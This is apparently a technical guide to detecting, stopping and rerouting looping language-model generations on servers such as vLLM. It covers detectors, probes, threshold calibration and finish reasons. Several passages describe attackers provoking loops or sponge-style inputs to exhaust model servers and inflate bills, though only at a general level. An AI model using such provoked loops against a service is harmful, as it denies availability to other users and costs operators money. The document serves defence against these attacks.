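# Stopping and rerouting looping language model generations to prevent denial of service

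## How a generation loop uses up a model server

A generation loop occurs when a language model keeps repeating the same or nearly the same content until the server cuts it off at a preset length. Until then, the request occupies hardware that other users need. Loops occur by accident, more often in small models and at settings that leave little randomness. An attacker can also provoke them to cause a denial of service, an attack that exhausts a service instead of breaking into it. As a defence, a program checks for signs of a loop during generation, and the server then ends, repairs or moves the request.

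### From the prompt to the last token

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li et al., 2023), which introduced the open-source serving engine vLLM, divides this work into two phases. In the prompt phase, the model processes the user's input in parallel and computes probabilities for the first new token. In the generation phase, it takes the token just chosen, computes probabilities for the next one, and repeats. Each step must wait for the previous one to finish, so a reply of 400 tokens needs roughly 400 passes through the model.

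Generation normally ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token, a special vocabulary entry it learns to output when an answer is complete. Otherwise, the server stops at the output cap, the largest number of tokens a request may generate, which operators and clients of vLLM set with the parameter `max_tokens`. In a loop, each repeat tends to make another more likely, so the end token does not come and only the cap stops generation. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka recommends such a limit as a safety bound. The bound is loose because an operator has to set it high enough for the longest legitimate answer, and a loop can use all of those tokens.

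A request also takes up memory while it runs. To compute the next token, the model's attention layers need two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token at every layer. Servers store these vectors in the accelerator's memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them at each step. The cache grows with every token and lasts as long as the request does. For OPT-13B, an older model with 13 billion parameters, Kwon and colleagues put it at 800 KB per token, or 1.6 GB for a sequence of 2,048 tokens. On a 40 GB accelerator, the model's weights took 26 GB and the cache had 12 GB, enough for about 15,700 tokens across all requests, or seven sequences of that length.

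A server processes requests in batches because a single request leaves most of the accelerator's computing power idle. Each time the chip reads the model's weights from memory, it uses them for every request in the batch. Under continuous batching, now the standard method, finished requests leave the batch after each step and waiting ones enter. The batch has a limited number of places (set in vLLM by `max_num_seqs`), and a request occupies its place and its cache until it finishes. A looping request therefore occupies both until it reaches the length cap.

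### A running example

In a hypothetical example, a server generates 50 tokens a second for each request. A healthy 400-token reply takes 8 seconds, while a loop that runs to an output cap of 4,096 tokens takes about 82 seconds. The loop's token amplification, meaning output tokens under attack divided by output tokens for comparable normal requests, is about 10. For ordinary chat, 400 tokens is a fairly long reply. *Breaking the Loop* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) places it at the 78th percentile of response length in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had with ChatGPT, and reports that more than 99.7% of responses are under 2,000 tokens. Reasoning models need more tokens because they produce a long intermediate text (the reasoning trace) before they answer.

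| Requests that loop | Mean time per request | Loops' share of output tokens | Loops' share of cache use over time | Most requests per second with 16 batch places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8.0 s | 0% | 0% | 2.0 |
| 1% | 8.7 s | about 9% | about 51% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 15.4 s | about 53% | about 92% | 1.0 |

The cache-use column multiplies the memory a request holds by how long it holds it. The cache grows with the text, so this product rises with the square of the length, and a loop ten times as long as a healthy reply uses about 105 times as much. The calculation leaves out the prompt, which also takes up cache and would lower the loops' share. Even so, an operator who counts only tokens will underestimate the effect of a 1% loop rate on memory.

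### When one long request delays the others

How much of this other users notice depends on the scheduler. The simplest case is a server that handles one request at a time, as small and local deployments often do. *Clairvoyant* (2026) presents a scheduler designed for this setting. A short request that arrives behind a long one waits until the long one finishes. In the running example, somebody who wants an 8-second reply may wait 82 seconds for it to begin.

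Continuous batching removes most of that delay as long as the server has capacity to spare. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran the model Qwen3-8B on vLLM with 16 batch places and made between half and three quarters of the requests attacks that provoke loops. Normal users waited only about 3 to 5.7% longer for their first token, and each further token took about 7% longer. Each token takes longer because the accelerator must read the entire cache of every running request at every step. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for ordinary traffic, where 40 short requests slowed by 2 to 7% at the median when 8 long ones shared the batch. Those long requests had only 800 tokens each, a fifth of the cap in the running example.

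According to these findings, one loop does not freeze everybody else, provided the server has enough spare capacity. Wang and colleagues show that the average extra wait before a normal user's first token is at most the time the server needs to process the attacker's prompt, divided by the number of batch places. This bound does not depend on the length of the attacker's output. It does require free cache memory and utilisation below 1 − 1/B, where B is the number of places; with 16 places that is about 94%. Loops themselves push a server towards this limit. If 1.2 requests arrive per second in the running example, healthy traffic fills 9.6 of the 16 places on average. If 1% of requests loop, the average rises to 10.5. If 10% loop, the traffic needs 18.5 places, more than the server has, and the queue grows for as long as the load lasts.

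A server can run out of memory before it runs out of places for requests. Many servers admit requests in order of arrival, so if the first request in the queue needs more cache than is free, the requests behind it also wait, including those that would fit. For this reason, *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) still treats queue blocking as an open problem under continuous batching. When Wang and colleagues deliberately exhausted the cache, the wait for the first token rose to between 75 and 742 times its normal level in the worst cases.

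A server that runs short of cache can also preempt requests, removing them from the batch and freeing their memory. According to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* guide, the current version recomputes their cache once space is available again, which adds latency. In the design Kwon and colleagues describe, the scheduler preempts the newest requests first. A loop that has run for a minute is one of the oldest requests in the batch, so the server will preempt newer, healthy requests before the loop.

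### What repeats

The simplest loops repeat a string exactly, such as one phrase or one emoji, up to the cap. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appears in it at least 20 times.

Other loops change a detail with each repetition. Yu and colleagues show a response that repeatedly explains how to create a database table, using a new table name each time. They use "recurrent generation" to mean highly similar passages that continue until the output cap, explicitly including passages that differ in variables or file names. An exact-match rule can miss such a loop if every stretch of text it compares contains the changing detail.

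In reasoning traces, a model may also return to the same idea in new words. Pipis and colleagues describe a trace in which a small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, worked on a competition problem about pairing letters. It counted the pairings correctly, derived the same elementary fact about the pairs several times, and then repeated one sentence without end. In another trace, the model made an error, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same error. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) grouped the sentences of a trace into 200 clusters by the model's internal representations of them, and found that the trace began to cycle through the same few clusters before any wording recurred. The onset of a loop, its first token, therefore depends partly on how a loop is defined, because meaning can start to repeat well before the text does. A model that checks its work twice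 also returns to an earlier idea, and a defence should not interrupt it.

### Accidental and provoked loops

Sebastian Raschka lists several causes of accidental loops, including decoding that always picks the most probable token, duplicate records in the training data, a wrong chat template and code that fails to recognise the end token. The last two are configuration faults, which an operator should rule out before installing any monitor.

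How often loops occur depends strongly on the model, settings and task. Pipis and colleagues found that when the most probable token was chosen at every step, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers to competition mathematics, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on. More randomness removed most of the loops, but the small model's answers were still longer than QwQ-32B's. Duan and colleagues tested a wider range of models, most of them from 2025. On a mathematics competition and a set of graduate-level questions, open reasoning models looped in 0 to 10% of cases, and nearly all the models reached through a commercial interface did not loop at all. The mathematics set is so small that one looping answer adds more than three percentage points to the rate. On 700 tasks chosen to induce loops, such as long division to many digits, the open reasoning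 models looped in 15 to 62% of cases and the commercial ones in 5 to 23%. For the running example, 1% is therefore a plausible rate for a service with a mixed workload, while 10% suggests a model prone to looping, an unusual workload or an attack.

Attacks on a model's running time are older than chatbots. In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues observed that research on machine-learning security had covered confidentiality and integrity but neglected availability. They built inputs that maximise energy use and latency, and called them sponge examples because they soak up energy. The attack exploits the gap between a network's average and worst-case performance on inputs of the same size. In translation models, part of that gap comes from the number of tokens. A misspelt word breaks into more tokens than a correct one, and the model keeps generating until it emits an end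 token, so longer output takes more passes. The 2021 version, revised for a security conference, reports energy increases by a factor of 10 to 200. Against Microsoft's Azure translation service, a 50-character input raised the response time from about 1 millisecond to 6 seconds.

*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes how attacks progressed from sponge examples to "sponge poisoning", in which the attacker tampers with training data, and then to direct changes in a model's weights. In large language models, output length became the obvious target because replies can run to thousands of tokens. Some attackers use optimisation to find inputs that delay the end token, while others ask for something that takes very long to answer. Yu and colleagues provoked loops in all eight models they tested. Accidental and provoked loops look the same on a server, so the same monitor can detect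 both, but an attacker will send more such requests and can adapt them to the defence.

### Lost availability and the inflated bill

When a server's capacity is fixed, loops lengthen the queue, and users wait or give up. If the provider adds capacity on demand, users may notice nothing, but whoever pays for the tokens gets a larger bill. Security practitioners call an attack meant to run up this bill "denial of wallet". At $1.50 per million output tokens, a price Wang and colleagues use for illustration, a million healthy replies of 400 tokens cost $600, while a million loops that run to the token cap cost about $6,100.

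An attacker who buys access directly from a model provider pays for every loop, which makes the attack less appealing. If the attacker instead uses an online shop's free support chat, the shop pays. Operators of such applications therefore have a reason to detect loops even if they don't run their own accelerators.

### The choice after an alarm

A monitor is a program that scores the output or the model's internal state during generation, and an alarm signals that the score has crossed the threshold for action. One option for the operator is then an early stop, which ends the generation at once and frees its place in the batch and its cache. Stopping at an alarm at token 1,000, after 20 seconds, saves 3,096 tokens and about 62 seconds, but leaves the user with an unfinished and partly repetitive text. Another option is in-place recovery, which changes the state or the sampling of the running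 generation so that it leaves the loop and continues. This keeps the earlier work, but the request continues to occupy memory until it finishes.

Rerouting runs the stopped request again, sometimes with other decoding settings, on another model or in another queue. If the new attempt succeeds with a normal reply of 400 tokens, the request has used 1,400 tokens, about a third of what the full loop would have used. If the new attempt also loops and runs to the cap, the total is 5,096 tokens, 1,000 more than if the first loop had been left to run.

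## Choosing a loop detector and setting its alarm

The data available to a loop detector depends on who runs the model. A company that calls a model through another firm's interface sees the text and sometimes the probability of each token. An operator that runs the model on its own accelerators can also read the activations, which are the numbers the network's layers compute to produce each token. Detectors that read text are easier to install, but some that read activations can react before any text has repeated, though only on some models. The operator has to set an alarm threshold for either kind.

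### Exact copies in the output

The serving engine vLLM has a built-in detector, `repetition_detection`, which ends a response when the same pattern of tokens has occurred a set number of times. `min_pattern_size` and `max_pattern_size` set the shortest and longest patterns to look for, in tokens, and `min_count` sets the number of occurrences, which must be at least 2. The detector is off by default because `max_pattern_size` defaults to 0. A `min_pattern_size` of 0 is treated as 1. The settings apply to a single request, so an operator who accepts requests from strangers has to make sure that every request includes them.

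The parameter reference gives the text "abcdabcdabcd" as an example. Assuming each letter is one token, patterns may be 1 to 4 tokens long and `min_count` is 3, the detector stops the response after the twelfth token, when the output consists of three copies of abcd. After six tokens, the output divides into ab, cd and ab, so no two-token pattern has occurred three times in a row. After nine, it divides into abc, dab and cda, which also differ. A `min_count` of 2 would stop the response after eight tokens. With a maximum pattern size of 3, the detector would never stop it, because no pattern of three or fewer tokens repeats consecutively in this text.

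The example assumes exact, consecutive copies at the end of the output. The reference does not specify this, although its other example, a row of one emoji, is consistent with it. An operator should therefore test the installed version before relying on it. vLLM's debugging parameter `trace_decode_token_ids` makes the engine emit a prescribed sequence of tokens. If the engine accepts this parameter together with the loop detector's settings, an operator can use it to replay stored loops and healthy answers.

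A rule that triggers when a P-token pattern has occurred c times needs P × c tokens to trigger. In the running example, the model generates 50 tokens a second and repeats a 100-token paragraph, so a count of 3 triggers the rule after 300 tokens, or 6 seconds. A count of 20 would trigger it after 2,000 tokens, or 40 seconds, about half of what the full loop would have used.

A low count therefore suits long patterns but is dangerous for short ones. With a minimum size of 1 and a count of 3, any three identical tokens in a row end the response, even in a table border or a row of dots. Because the same `min_count` applies to every pattern size, the way to prevent this is to raise the minimum size. With a `min_pattern_size` of 20 and a count of 4, no run shorter than 80 tokens can trigger the rule. A loop of a single emoji still triggers it, because twenty copies of the emoji also form a 20-token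 pattern. To catch every short cycle this way, the maximum size should be at least about twice the minimum.

### Copies with small changes

Suppose a model repeats a 60-token paragraph with a new number each time. No two copies match, so a rule that requires identical back-to-back copies won't stop the loop before the output cap. A rule that counts recurring strings anywhere in the output can catch it, because the 59 tokens between one number and the next stay the same. This loop would meet Pipis and colleagues' criterion of 20 occurrences of the same 30-token string after about 1,200 tokens.

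Other scores measure how repetitive a stretch of text is, without requiring any particular string to recur. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors of this kind. One computes the share of n-token strings in a window of recent text that repeat an earlier string. Another does the same for single tokens. The table shows both scores for the twelve letters above and for a version in which the last letter of each copy changes.

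| Detector | abcdabcdabcd | abcdabceabcf |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies (sizes 1 to 4, count 3) | alarm | no alarm |
| Share of three-token strings that repeat an earlier one | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Share of single tokens that repeat an earlier one | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Small changes in the text lower the score less when the comparison is looser, but normal text also scores higher because it often reuses common words. De Negri and colleagues had to use long windows of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens to separate loops from normal text with these two scores.

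String length involves a similar compromise. Short strings recur in healthy mathematics and code, so the rule has to require many copies. Long strings rarely recur in healthy text, but a loop that changes a word every fifty tokens never repeats a 96-token string. De Negri and colleagues tuned the string length on data from three models and found that the best value was 24 tokens for one and 96 for another.

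### Falling uncertainty

A model's next-token probabilities also change in a loop. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it is close to zero when one token is nearly certain. Duan and colleagues saw entropy fall towards zero as the text began to repeat in the two models they examined most closely. If a server returns token probabilities, a detector can use this signal without access to the model's activations.

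Entropy proved slow as an alarm. Healthy answers also contain stretches in which every token is predictable, so De Negri and colleagues had to average entropy over 256 or 512 tokens. With windows of 64 tokens or fewer, some healthy responses reached the top of the scale, which left almost no room for a threshold that would catch loops. With the longer windows, the alarm typically came 496 to 964 tokens after the loop began, depending on the model.

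### Similar activations

Yu and colleagues observed that a looping model keeps returning to nearly the same internal state, and built RecurrentDetector to detect this. For each token, the detector records which artificial neurons are active across all the model's layers. It measures the similarity of two tokens as the share of neurons in the same state, active or inactive, and keeps each token's highest similarity to any other token in the sequence. Averaged over six open models, this maximum stayed around 0.85 in normal text and rose above 0.95 in loops.

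A small three-layer neural network takes these maxima, once in their original order and once sorted by size, and outputs the probability of a loop. It first runs when a response reaches 400 tokens, then again after each new token. Normal replies shorter than that can't cause false alarms, but a loop that begins at token 50 runs for 350 tokens before the first test. The paper gives the network's input size as 120 numbers but doesn't explain how the maxima for 400 or more tokens are reduced to that size, so anyone who rebuilds the detector has to choose a method.

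Yu and colleagues used 1,000 ordinary user prompts and, for each model, 200 prompts that had provoked a loop and 200 that had failed to. They trained the detector on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. On average, it classified 95.24% of responses correctly and raised false alarms on 2.59% of healthy ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of loops caught, was 0.87.

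The results behind these averages varied widely between models. Recall, the share of loops that the detector caught, was between 0.92 and 1.00 on four of the six models, but only 0.60 on Llama 2 7B and 0.50 on Llama 2 13B. On Llama 2 13B, the detector missed half the loops but was still 95.18% accurate. It raised no false alarms on that model, so the missed loops were its only errors. Only about a tenth of the test responses must therefore have been loops, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been about 90% accurate.

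Yu and colleagues suggest that newer models have more consistent activation patterns, which would explain the better results on Llama 3, but six models are too few to confirm this. All the looping responses came from prompts built to provoke loops, so the recall figures may not hold for accidental loops in ordinary conversations. The study provoked loops in eight models, but the detector covers only the six open ones because outsiders cannot read the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

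### Warning signs in a reasoning trace

Duan and colleagues tried to raise the alarm before the text starts to repeat. They used LoopBench, their set of 700 loop-inducing tasks. GPT-5 wrote 100 tasks of each of seven kinds: square roots, long division, Newton's iteration, the Tower of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles, path planning and logical paradoxes.

The responses contained two types of loop, which call for different detectors. In a numerical loop the model repeats digits, and in a statement loop it repeats sentences. At moderate randomness, numerical loops were common in every type of open model, occurring in 9 to 30% of responses from reasoning models and 14 to 25% from the others. Statement loops occurred in 4 to 45% of responses from reasoning models but less than 3% from the others.

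Repeated digits can be correct, as in 1/7 = 0.142857142857..., so the early detector covers only statement loops. No LoopBench task asks for more than 500 digits, so Duan and colleagues count repeated digits as a loop only when the run exceeds 500 tokens. An operator could apply the same idea to an exact-copy rule by choosing a pattern size and repeat count whose product exceeds the longest run of digits that users legitimately need.

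The detector exploits a change that often precedes a statement loop. A model that cannot solve a problem produces more and more sentences that question its own work, often opening with "Wait" or "But". For each sentence, the detector averages the activations of the last layer and applies a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. This gives a score x, which is higher when a loop is likelier. One high score means little, so the detector accumulates evidence with a method called cumulative sum:

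S(i) = max(0, S(i−1) + x(i) − r)

Here S(i) is the running total after sentence i, and r is the average score in responses that do not loop. Scores above r raise the total and scores below r reduce it, but never below zero. The alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold h for p sentences in a row.

Suppose r is 0.2, h is 2 and p is 3, and seven sentences score 0.1, 0.9, 0.0, 1.2, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. The total runs 0, 0.7, 0.5, 1.5, 2.3, 3.2 and 4.3. The isolated high score at the second sentence has little effect. The scores stay high from the fourth sentence on, so the total passes 2 at the fifth and the alarm goes off at the seventh.

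On eight reasoning models, the detector flagged 64 to 76% of looping responses before the text began to repeat, on average about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also flagged 24 to 34% of healthy responses. That rate is too high to use the detector for stopping responses outright, especially where loops are rare, although Duan and colleagues call it low. About half of their test responses were loops, and the healthy ones came from the same difficult tasks, so false alarms might be less frequent in easier traffic.

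The false alarms are also more frequent than the calibration would predict. Duan and colleagues set h to between one and two times the highest total seen in 50 responses without loops. If the test responses had resembled those 50, only about 2% of the ones without loops should have exceeded that maximum. The higher rate suggests that the calibration responses were not representative.

Recognising a loop that has already started is much easier. A linear classifier on the same kind of activations distinguished sentences inside a statement loop from normal ones with 99.8% accuracy in both models that Duan and colleagues studied closely.

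### Alarms measured from the onset

To compare detectors on timing, we need to know where each loop began and how many false alarms each detector is allowed. De Negri and colleagues specified both in an evaluation procedure called PREWARN. They applied it to Apertus, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that are not reasoning models. Each model answered 3,630 prompts ten times, with moderate randomness and an output cap of 4,096 tokens. On the main test set, 3.2% of responses looped for Apertus, 7.8% for Llama and 8.6% for Mistral.

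Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, labelled every response that reached the cap as a loop or not a loop, and quoted the words where each loop began. Human reviewers then checked all of these responses in the test sets. They confirmed 97 to 99% of the loop labels and kept the marked starting point in 74 to 92% of the confirmed loops. Only one person checked each response, so agreement between reviewers is unknown.

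This study places the onset of a loop at the first token of the first copy. Nothing has repeated by then, so a rule that compares text cannot yet recognise the loop. Duan and colleagues measure their lead from the later point at which repetition appears in the text, and they average only over early alarms, so their figure of more than 1,300 tokens is not comparable with the smaller figures from PREWARN.

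The main detector in the PREWARN study is a probe, a linear classifier that reads the activations of a single layer at every token. De Negri and colleagues trained it to give a high score starting 256 tokens before the onset. They call the basic version "frozen" because it leaves the language model unchanged and reads activations that the model computes anyway. The table gives the median position of the first alarm, in tokens before or after the onset, and the percentage of loops on which each detector raised an alarm. Every detector was limited to false alarms on about 5% of healthy responses.

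| Detector | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 172 before (100%) | 137 before (100%) | 108 after (99%) |
| Repeated strings | 187 after (99%) | 156 after (81%) | 156 after (91%) |
| Share of repeated single tokens | 230 after (100%) | 262 after (100%) | 301 after (100%) |
| Average entropy | 536 after (100%) | 964 after (84%) | 496 after (97%) |
| Output length only | 3,276 after (100%) | 2,958 after (100%) | 3,688 after (100%) |

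On Apertus and Llama, the probe raised its first alarm before the onset in 66% and 59% of the loops. Some of this is luck, since random alarms also came before the onset in 25% and 34% of the loops they hit. On Mistral, the figures were 26% for the probe and 17% for random alarms, and the probe flagged tokens just before the onset no more often than tokens much earlier. The signs of a coming loop may be weak or absent in that model.

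De Negri and colleagues also tried an adapted probe, which adds small trainable components to the layers below it. It flagged more than twice as many tokens shortly before a loop began, but only slightly raised the share of loops with an early first alarm, from 66% to 70% on Apertus. It also needs a second pass through part of the model.

An operator who only wants the capacity back gains little from an early alarm over a slightly late one. The length rule fires at the cap, so the last row of the table also gives the typical length of an uninterrupted loop, about 3,300 tokens on Apertus. The repeated-string rule fires 187 tokens into the loop, after less than 4 seconds in the running example, and so avoids roughly 94% of it. The probe's earlier alarm matters more when the server will repair the response and continue it, because the text at that point contains no repetition that would encourage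 more.

Missed loops waste far more tokens than late alarms. On Llama, the repeated-string rule misses 19% of loops, and each of those generations runs to the cap. If the medians are typical, the rule saves about 77% of the tokens that loops would have used. The share of repeated single tokens raises the alarm about 100 tokens later but catches nearly every loop, so it saves about 91%. It is the better choice for Llama when activations aren't available.

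### A near-perfect score that saves nothing

Researchers often judge detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen loop gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy response. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. In the PREWARN study, the rule based only on output length reached 0.9990 on Apertus, 0.9988 on Llama and 0.9995 on Mistral. No other detector in the comparison did better on Llama or Mistral.

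This rule gives a score of 1 to the last token of a response that reaches the cap, and 0 to every other token. Every loop in the study runs to the cap, while only 0.1 to 0.2% of healthy responses do, so the rule separates the two almost perfectly. But it detects a loop only after the model has generated all 4,096 tokens, which is too late to save any of them.

AUROC misses this because it uses only the highest score in each response, wherever that score falls. De Negri and colleagues showed this by altering the scores of a probe with an AUROC of 0.9998. At a strict threshold, the original probe raised its first alarm before the onset in 24% of the loops it caught. The figure rose to 96% when they shuffled the scores within each response, and fell to 1% when they kept only the highest score. Neither change affected the AUROC. The accuracy and F1 scores that Yu and colleagues report also do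 not show how many tokens a loop had used when RecurrentDetector caught it.

### Setting the threshold

In PREWARN, the operator first chooses a false-alarm budget, the largest acceptable share of healthy responses on which the monitor raises an alarm. The threshold is then the lowest one that stays within this budget on a set of healthy responses kept for the purpose:

τ*(β) = min{τ : at most β × N of the N healthy responses contain a token with score τ or higher}

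Here τ is the threshold and β is the budget. To apply the formula, an operator collects healthy responses, runs the detector over them and records the highest score in each. With 2,000 responses and a budget of 1%, up to 20 may raise an alarm, so the operator sets the threshold just above the 21st-highest score. The operator then keeps the threshold fixed and checks the false-alarm rate on responses that weren't used to set it.

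The false-alarm budget has to apply to whole responses, because a monitor that checks every token can raise a false alarm at any of them. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 33% of 400-token responses and 86% of 2,000-token responses would have at least one. Real scores are not independent from one token to the next, but longer responses are still more likely to raise a false alarm.

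The false-alarm budget also determines whether a probe gives early warning. At 10%, the frozen probe's median first alarm came 253 tokens before the loop's onset on Apertus and 368 before it on Llama, but 57 after it on Mistral. At 1%, the median first alarm came after the onset on all three models, by 38 tokens on Apertus, 250 on Llama and 300 on Mistral, and the probe missed 11% of Mistral's loops. If an alarm ends the response, a budget of 1% or less is still more sensible, because most operators will not want to interrupt even one healthy response in twenty. A larger budget makes sense only where a false alarm does little harm to the answer.

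A threshold fits the traffic on which the operator set it. The probes in the PREWARN study raised false alarms on 4.5 to 5.6% of healthy responses to new prompts from the same sources, close to the intended 5%. The rate fell below 1% on competitive programming and medical questions, which De Negri and colleagues had kept out of training and calibration. The threshold was stricter than necessary for these questions, and the frozen probes' median first alarm came after the loop's onset on all three models, including the two on which it had previously come before the onset.

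Response length can shift the rate in the other direction. The probes flagged more of the tokens in longer healthy responses. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually began after the point where healthy responses ended, so the probes may partly have learned to recognise long answers. An operator who calibrates such a probe on short chats and applies it to long reasoning traces should expect more false alarms.

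Text-based detectors are easier to recalibrate than probes because the operator can run them over stored responses. A probe needs activations, so the operator has to run the model over those responses again. A probe is also specific to one model, so replacing the model requires training a new probe as well as setting a new threshold. For example, the best layer was the same in Apertus and Llama but much earlier in Mistral.

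### Repetition that the user wants

Some correct answers look like loops. A user may ask for the same line fifty times, or for a table of mostly zeros. Code often contains blocks that differ only in a name, and a model that looks for a solution by trying values one by one may write "N = 41", "N = 42" and so on in otherwise identical sentences.

De Negri and colleagues told their labelling model to treat repetition as legitimate if the prompt asks for it and the response does not run far past the requested amount, or if it is part of step-by-step work in which each repeat adds something. Their suggested test is to imagine deleting every occurrence except the first. If the answer would lose information needed for the task, the repetition is legitimate. Human reviewers still overturned 17 of the model's loop verdicts, mostly on lists of cases and searches that were still making progress.

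A detector cannot apply this test because it has no access to the purpose of the task or the rest of the answer. An exact-copy rule will stop the fifty identical lines just as it would stop a loop. A probe might tell the two apart, but De Negri and colleagues did not test whether theirs could.

An average false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for some kinds of output. If a tenth of all requests ask for tables or code, and all the false alarms fall on them, an overall false-alarm rate of 5% means that the monitor interrupts half of these requests. An operator should therefore measure the rate separately for lists, tables, code and long numbers. Since vLLM takes its detector settings with each request, an application can raise the repetition count or switch the rule off when it requests such output. But if outsiders can change these settings, an attacker can also switch the rule off.

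The published false-alarm rates are too pessimistic in one respect. De Negri and colleagues count a response as healthy if it repeats itself for a while and then ends on its own, so they count an alarm during the repetition as false, even though many operators would want it.

### Waiting for several flags in a row

A common way to reduce false alarms is to act only after several high scores in a row. Duan and colleagues found this necessary because their detector raised false alarms on 40–62% of healthy responses when a single sentence above the threshold could trigger it, compared with 24–34% when it waited for several. Waiting also lowered the share of loops caught early, from 72–86% to 64–76%.

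That comparison lets the false-alarm rate vary, so a higher threshold might have achieved the same reduction. De Negri and colleagues instead required 1, 16 or 64 flagged tokens in a row and reset the threshold each time, so that about 5% of healthy responses still raised an alarm. Requiring longer runs allowed a lower threshold, because isolated high scores no longer raised an alarm, and the probes therefore flagged more tokens before and during loops. The first alarm came no earlier, because the monitor had to wait for the full run of flagged tokens. On Mistral, requiring 64 flags instead of one moved the frozen probe's median alarm from 108 to 114 tokens after the loop's onset. An operator who adds such a requirement should recalibrate, because the old threshold will be higher than the target false-alarm rate requires.

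## Stopping the generation and returning a usable result

After stopping a generation early, the operator has to decide what to return in place of the unfinished answer and how to mark it as incomplete, so that no person or program mistakes it for a finished answer.

### From the alarm to a free place in the batch

Suppose a response in the running example starts repeating a 50-token paragraph at token 400. The operator has set vLLM's `repetition_detection` to a count of 4, so vLLM detects the loop at about token 600, after 12 seconds. Its matching code compares the newest tokens with the ones immediately before them, so it detects only exact, consecutive copies at the end of the output.

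The engine then marks the request as finished and computes no more tokens for it. vLLM schedules requests at every step, so a waiting request can take the finished one's place in the batch, and usually its cache memory, at the next step. With an output cap of 4,096 tokens, the stop saves 3,496 tokens, or about 70 seconds of decoding. This is 85% of the full loop's tokens but about 98% of its cache use over time, because the cache is largest towards the end.

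A request's cache does not always become free at the same time as its place. In deployments that spread the work over several machines, a server may hold the cache for a while after the request has finished. A change to vLLM's scheduler frees this memory sooner if the client aborts such a request. Operators should therefore monitor free cache as well as the number of running requests.

A monitor outside the engine has to cancel the request itself. vLLM handles stop strings, which are pieces of text a client chooses to end a response, in a similar way. junuxyz's *Rereading Inside vLLM with code* shows that the engine first processes the new output and then aborts any request whose text contains a stop string. At 50 tokens a second, the model generates five more tokens for every tenth of a second between alarm and abort. A monitor that reads streamed text may also receive it late, because vLLM's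 `stream_interval` setting groups several tokens into one message. At the same speed, with an interval of 50, some tokens arrive a second after the model produced them.

The parameter `min_tokens`, which sets a minimum response length, may also delay a stop. In an older version of vLLM that predates the repetition detector, responses below the minimum skipped the other stop checks. Operators who use this parameter should test whether the detector still works on responses below the minimum.

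### How the client learns that the answer is incomplete

Each finished request has a finish reason, a short label for why generation ended. The teaching page *Lab 01-05 — Stop Conditions & Finish Reasons* explains that, by convention, `stop` means the answer is complete and `length` means a limit cut it off. vLLM's engine also has `abort` for requests the client cancelled, `error` for internal faults and `repetition` for responses the loop detector ended. vLLM added `repetition` fairly recently, after version 0.14.0 and no later than 0.17.0.

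The server always turns an `error` into HTTP status 500, the general code for a server fault. Since `repetition` is a separate reason, an early stop should reach the client as an ordinary response with unfinished text. But the label passes through the API server and often a client library, and either may change or drop it before the application reads it. NVIDIA's *Enum Finish Reason* documents one such library, which translates the labels of several providers into common values such as "Complete" and "Length". *I used to use langchain as the client*, a post on vLLM's forum, describes giving up on the LangChain library because it did not provide access to the related `stop_reason` field. The safest check is to trigger a repetition stop and look at the value the application receives.

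Other serving software gives the client less information about why generation stopped. LMDeploy, an engine from the InternLM project, added a similar feature in March 2026. In *support repetition ngram logits processor* (2026), grimoire describes a component that forces the model to produce a stop token once repeated strings exceed a threshold. If the engine labels this token like any other stop token, the client receives `stop`, which doesn't indicate that a loop occurred. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI v1 API* has separate stop reasons for the token limit and for an invalid function call, but groups all causes without their own label under "Other".

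### Partial text, trimmed text or an error

The table compares the operator's options for the response that looped at token 400. The last row applies to reasoning models, assuming the loop occurred in the reasoning trace and the answer takes 400 tokens.

| Action after the alarm | Tokens in the result | Time until the result is complete | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the partial text | 600 | 12 s | The text ends in four copies of a paragraph |
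| Trim the repeated tail | 450 | 12 s | The reader does not notice that the ending is missing |
| Return an error | 0 | 12 s | The client retries and restarts the loop |
| Close the reasoning trace and ask for the answer | 400 | about 20 s | The answer depends on unfinished reasoning |

Returning the partial text is the simplest option. vLLM's documentation doesn't describe any trimming after a repetition stop, so the output will probably contain all four copies. This is often acceptable in a chat, because the user can see what went wrong and still use the first 400 tokens.

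To trim an exact loop, a program needs the length of the repeated pattern, P. It moves backward through the output, checking whether each token equals the one P places later. The first mismatch marks the last token before the loop. The program keeps everything through that token, plus the next P tokens, which are the first copy of the pattern. For example, in the string xyabcdabcdabcd, with one token per letter and P = 4, every comparison succeeds until the program reaches y, which differs from the d four places later, so it keeps xyabcd.

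The program should use the shortest pattern that repeats throughout the looping stretch. If the detector matches a run of the same emoji as a 20-token pattern, trimming with P = 20 would leave twenty emojis in the answer.

This method fails if each copy contains a changed number or name, because the comparison stops at the first change. The program then has to estimate the onset another way, such as from the first occurrence of a string that recurs later. The position of an alarm does not reveal the onset either. The probes De Negri and colleagues tested often raised the alarm more than a hundred tokens too early or too late for the program to cut the text there.

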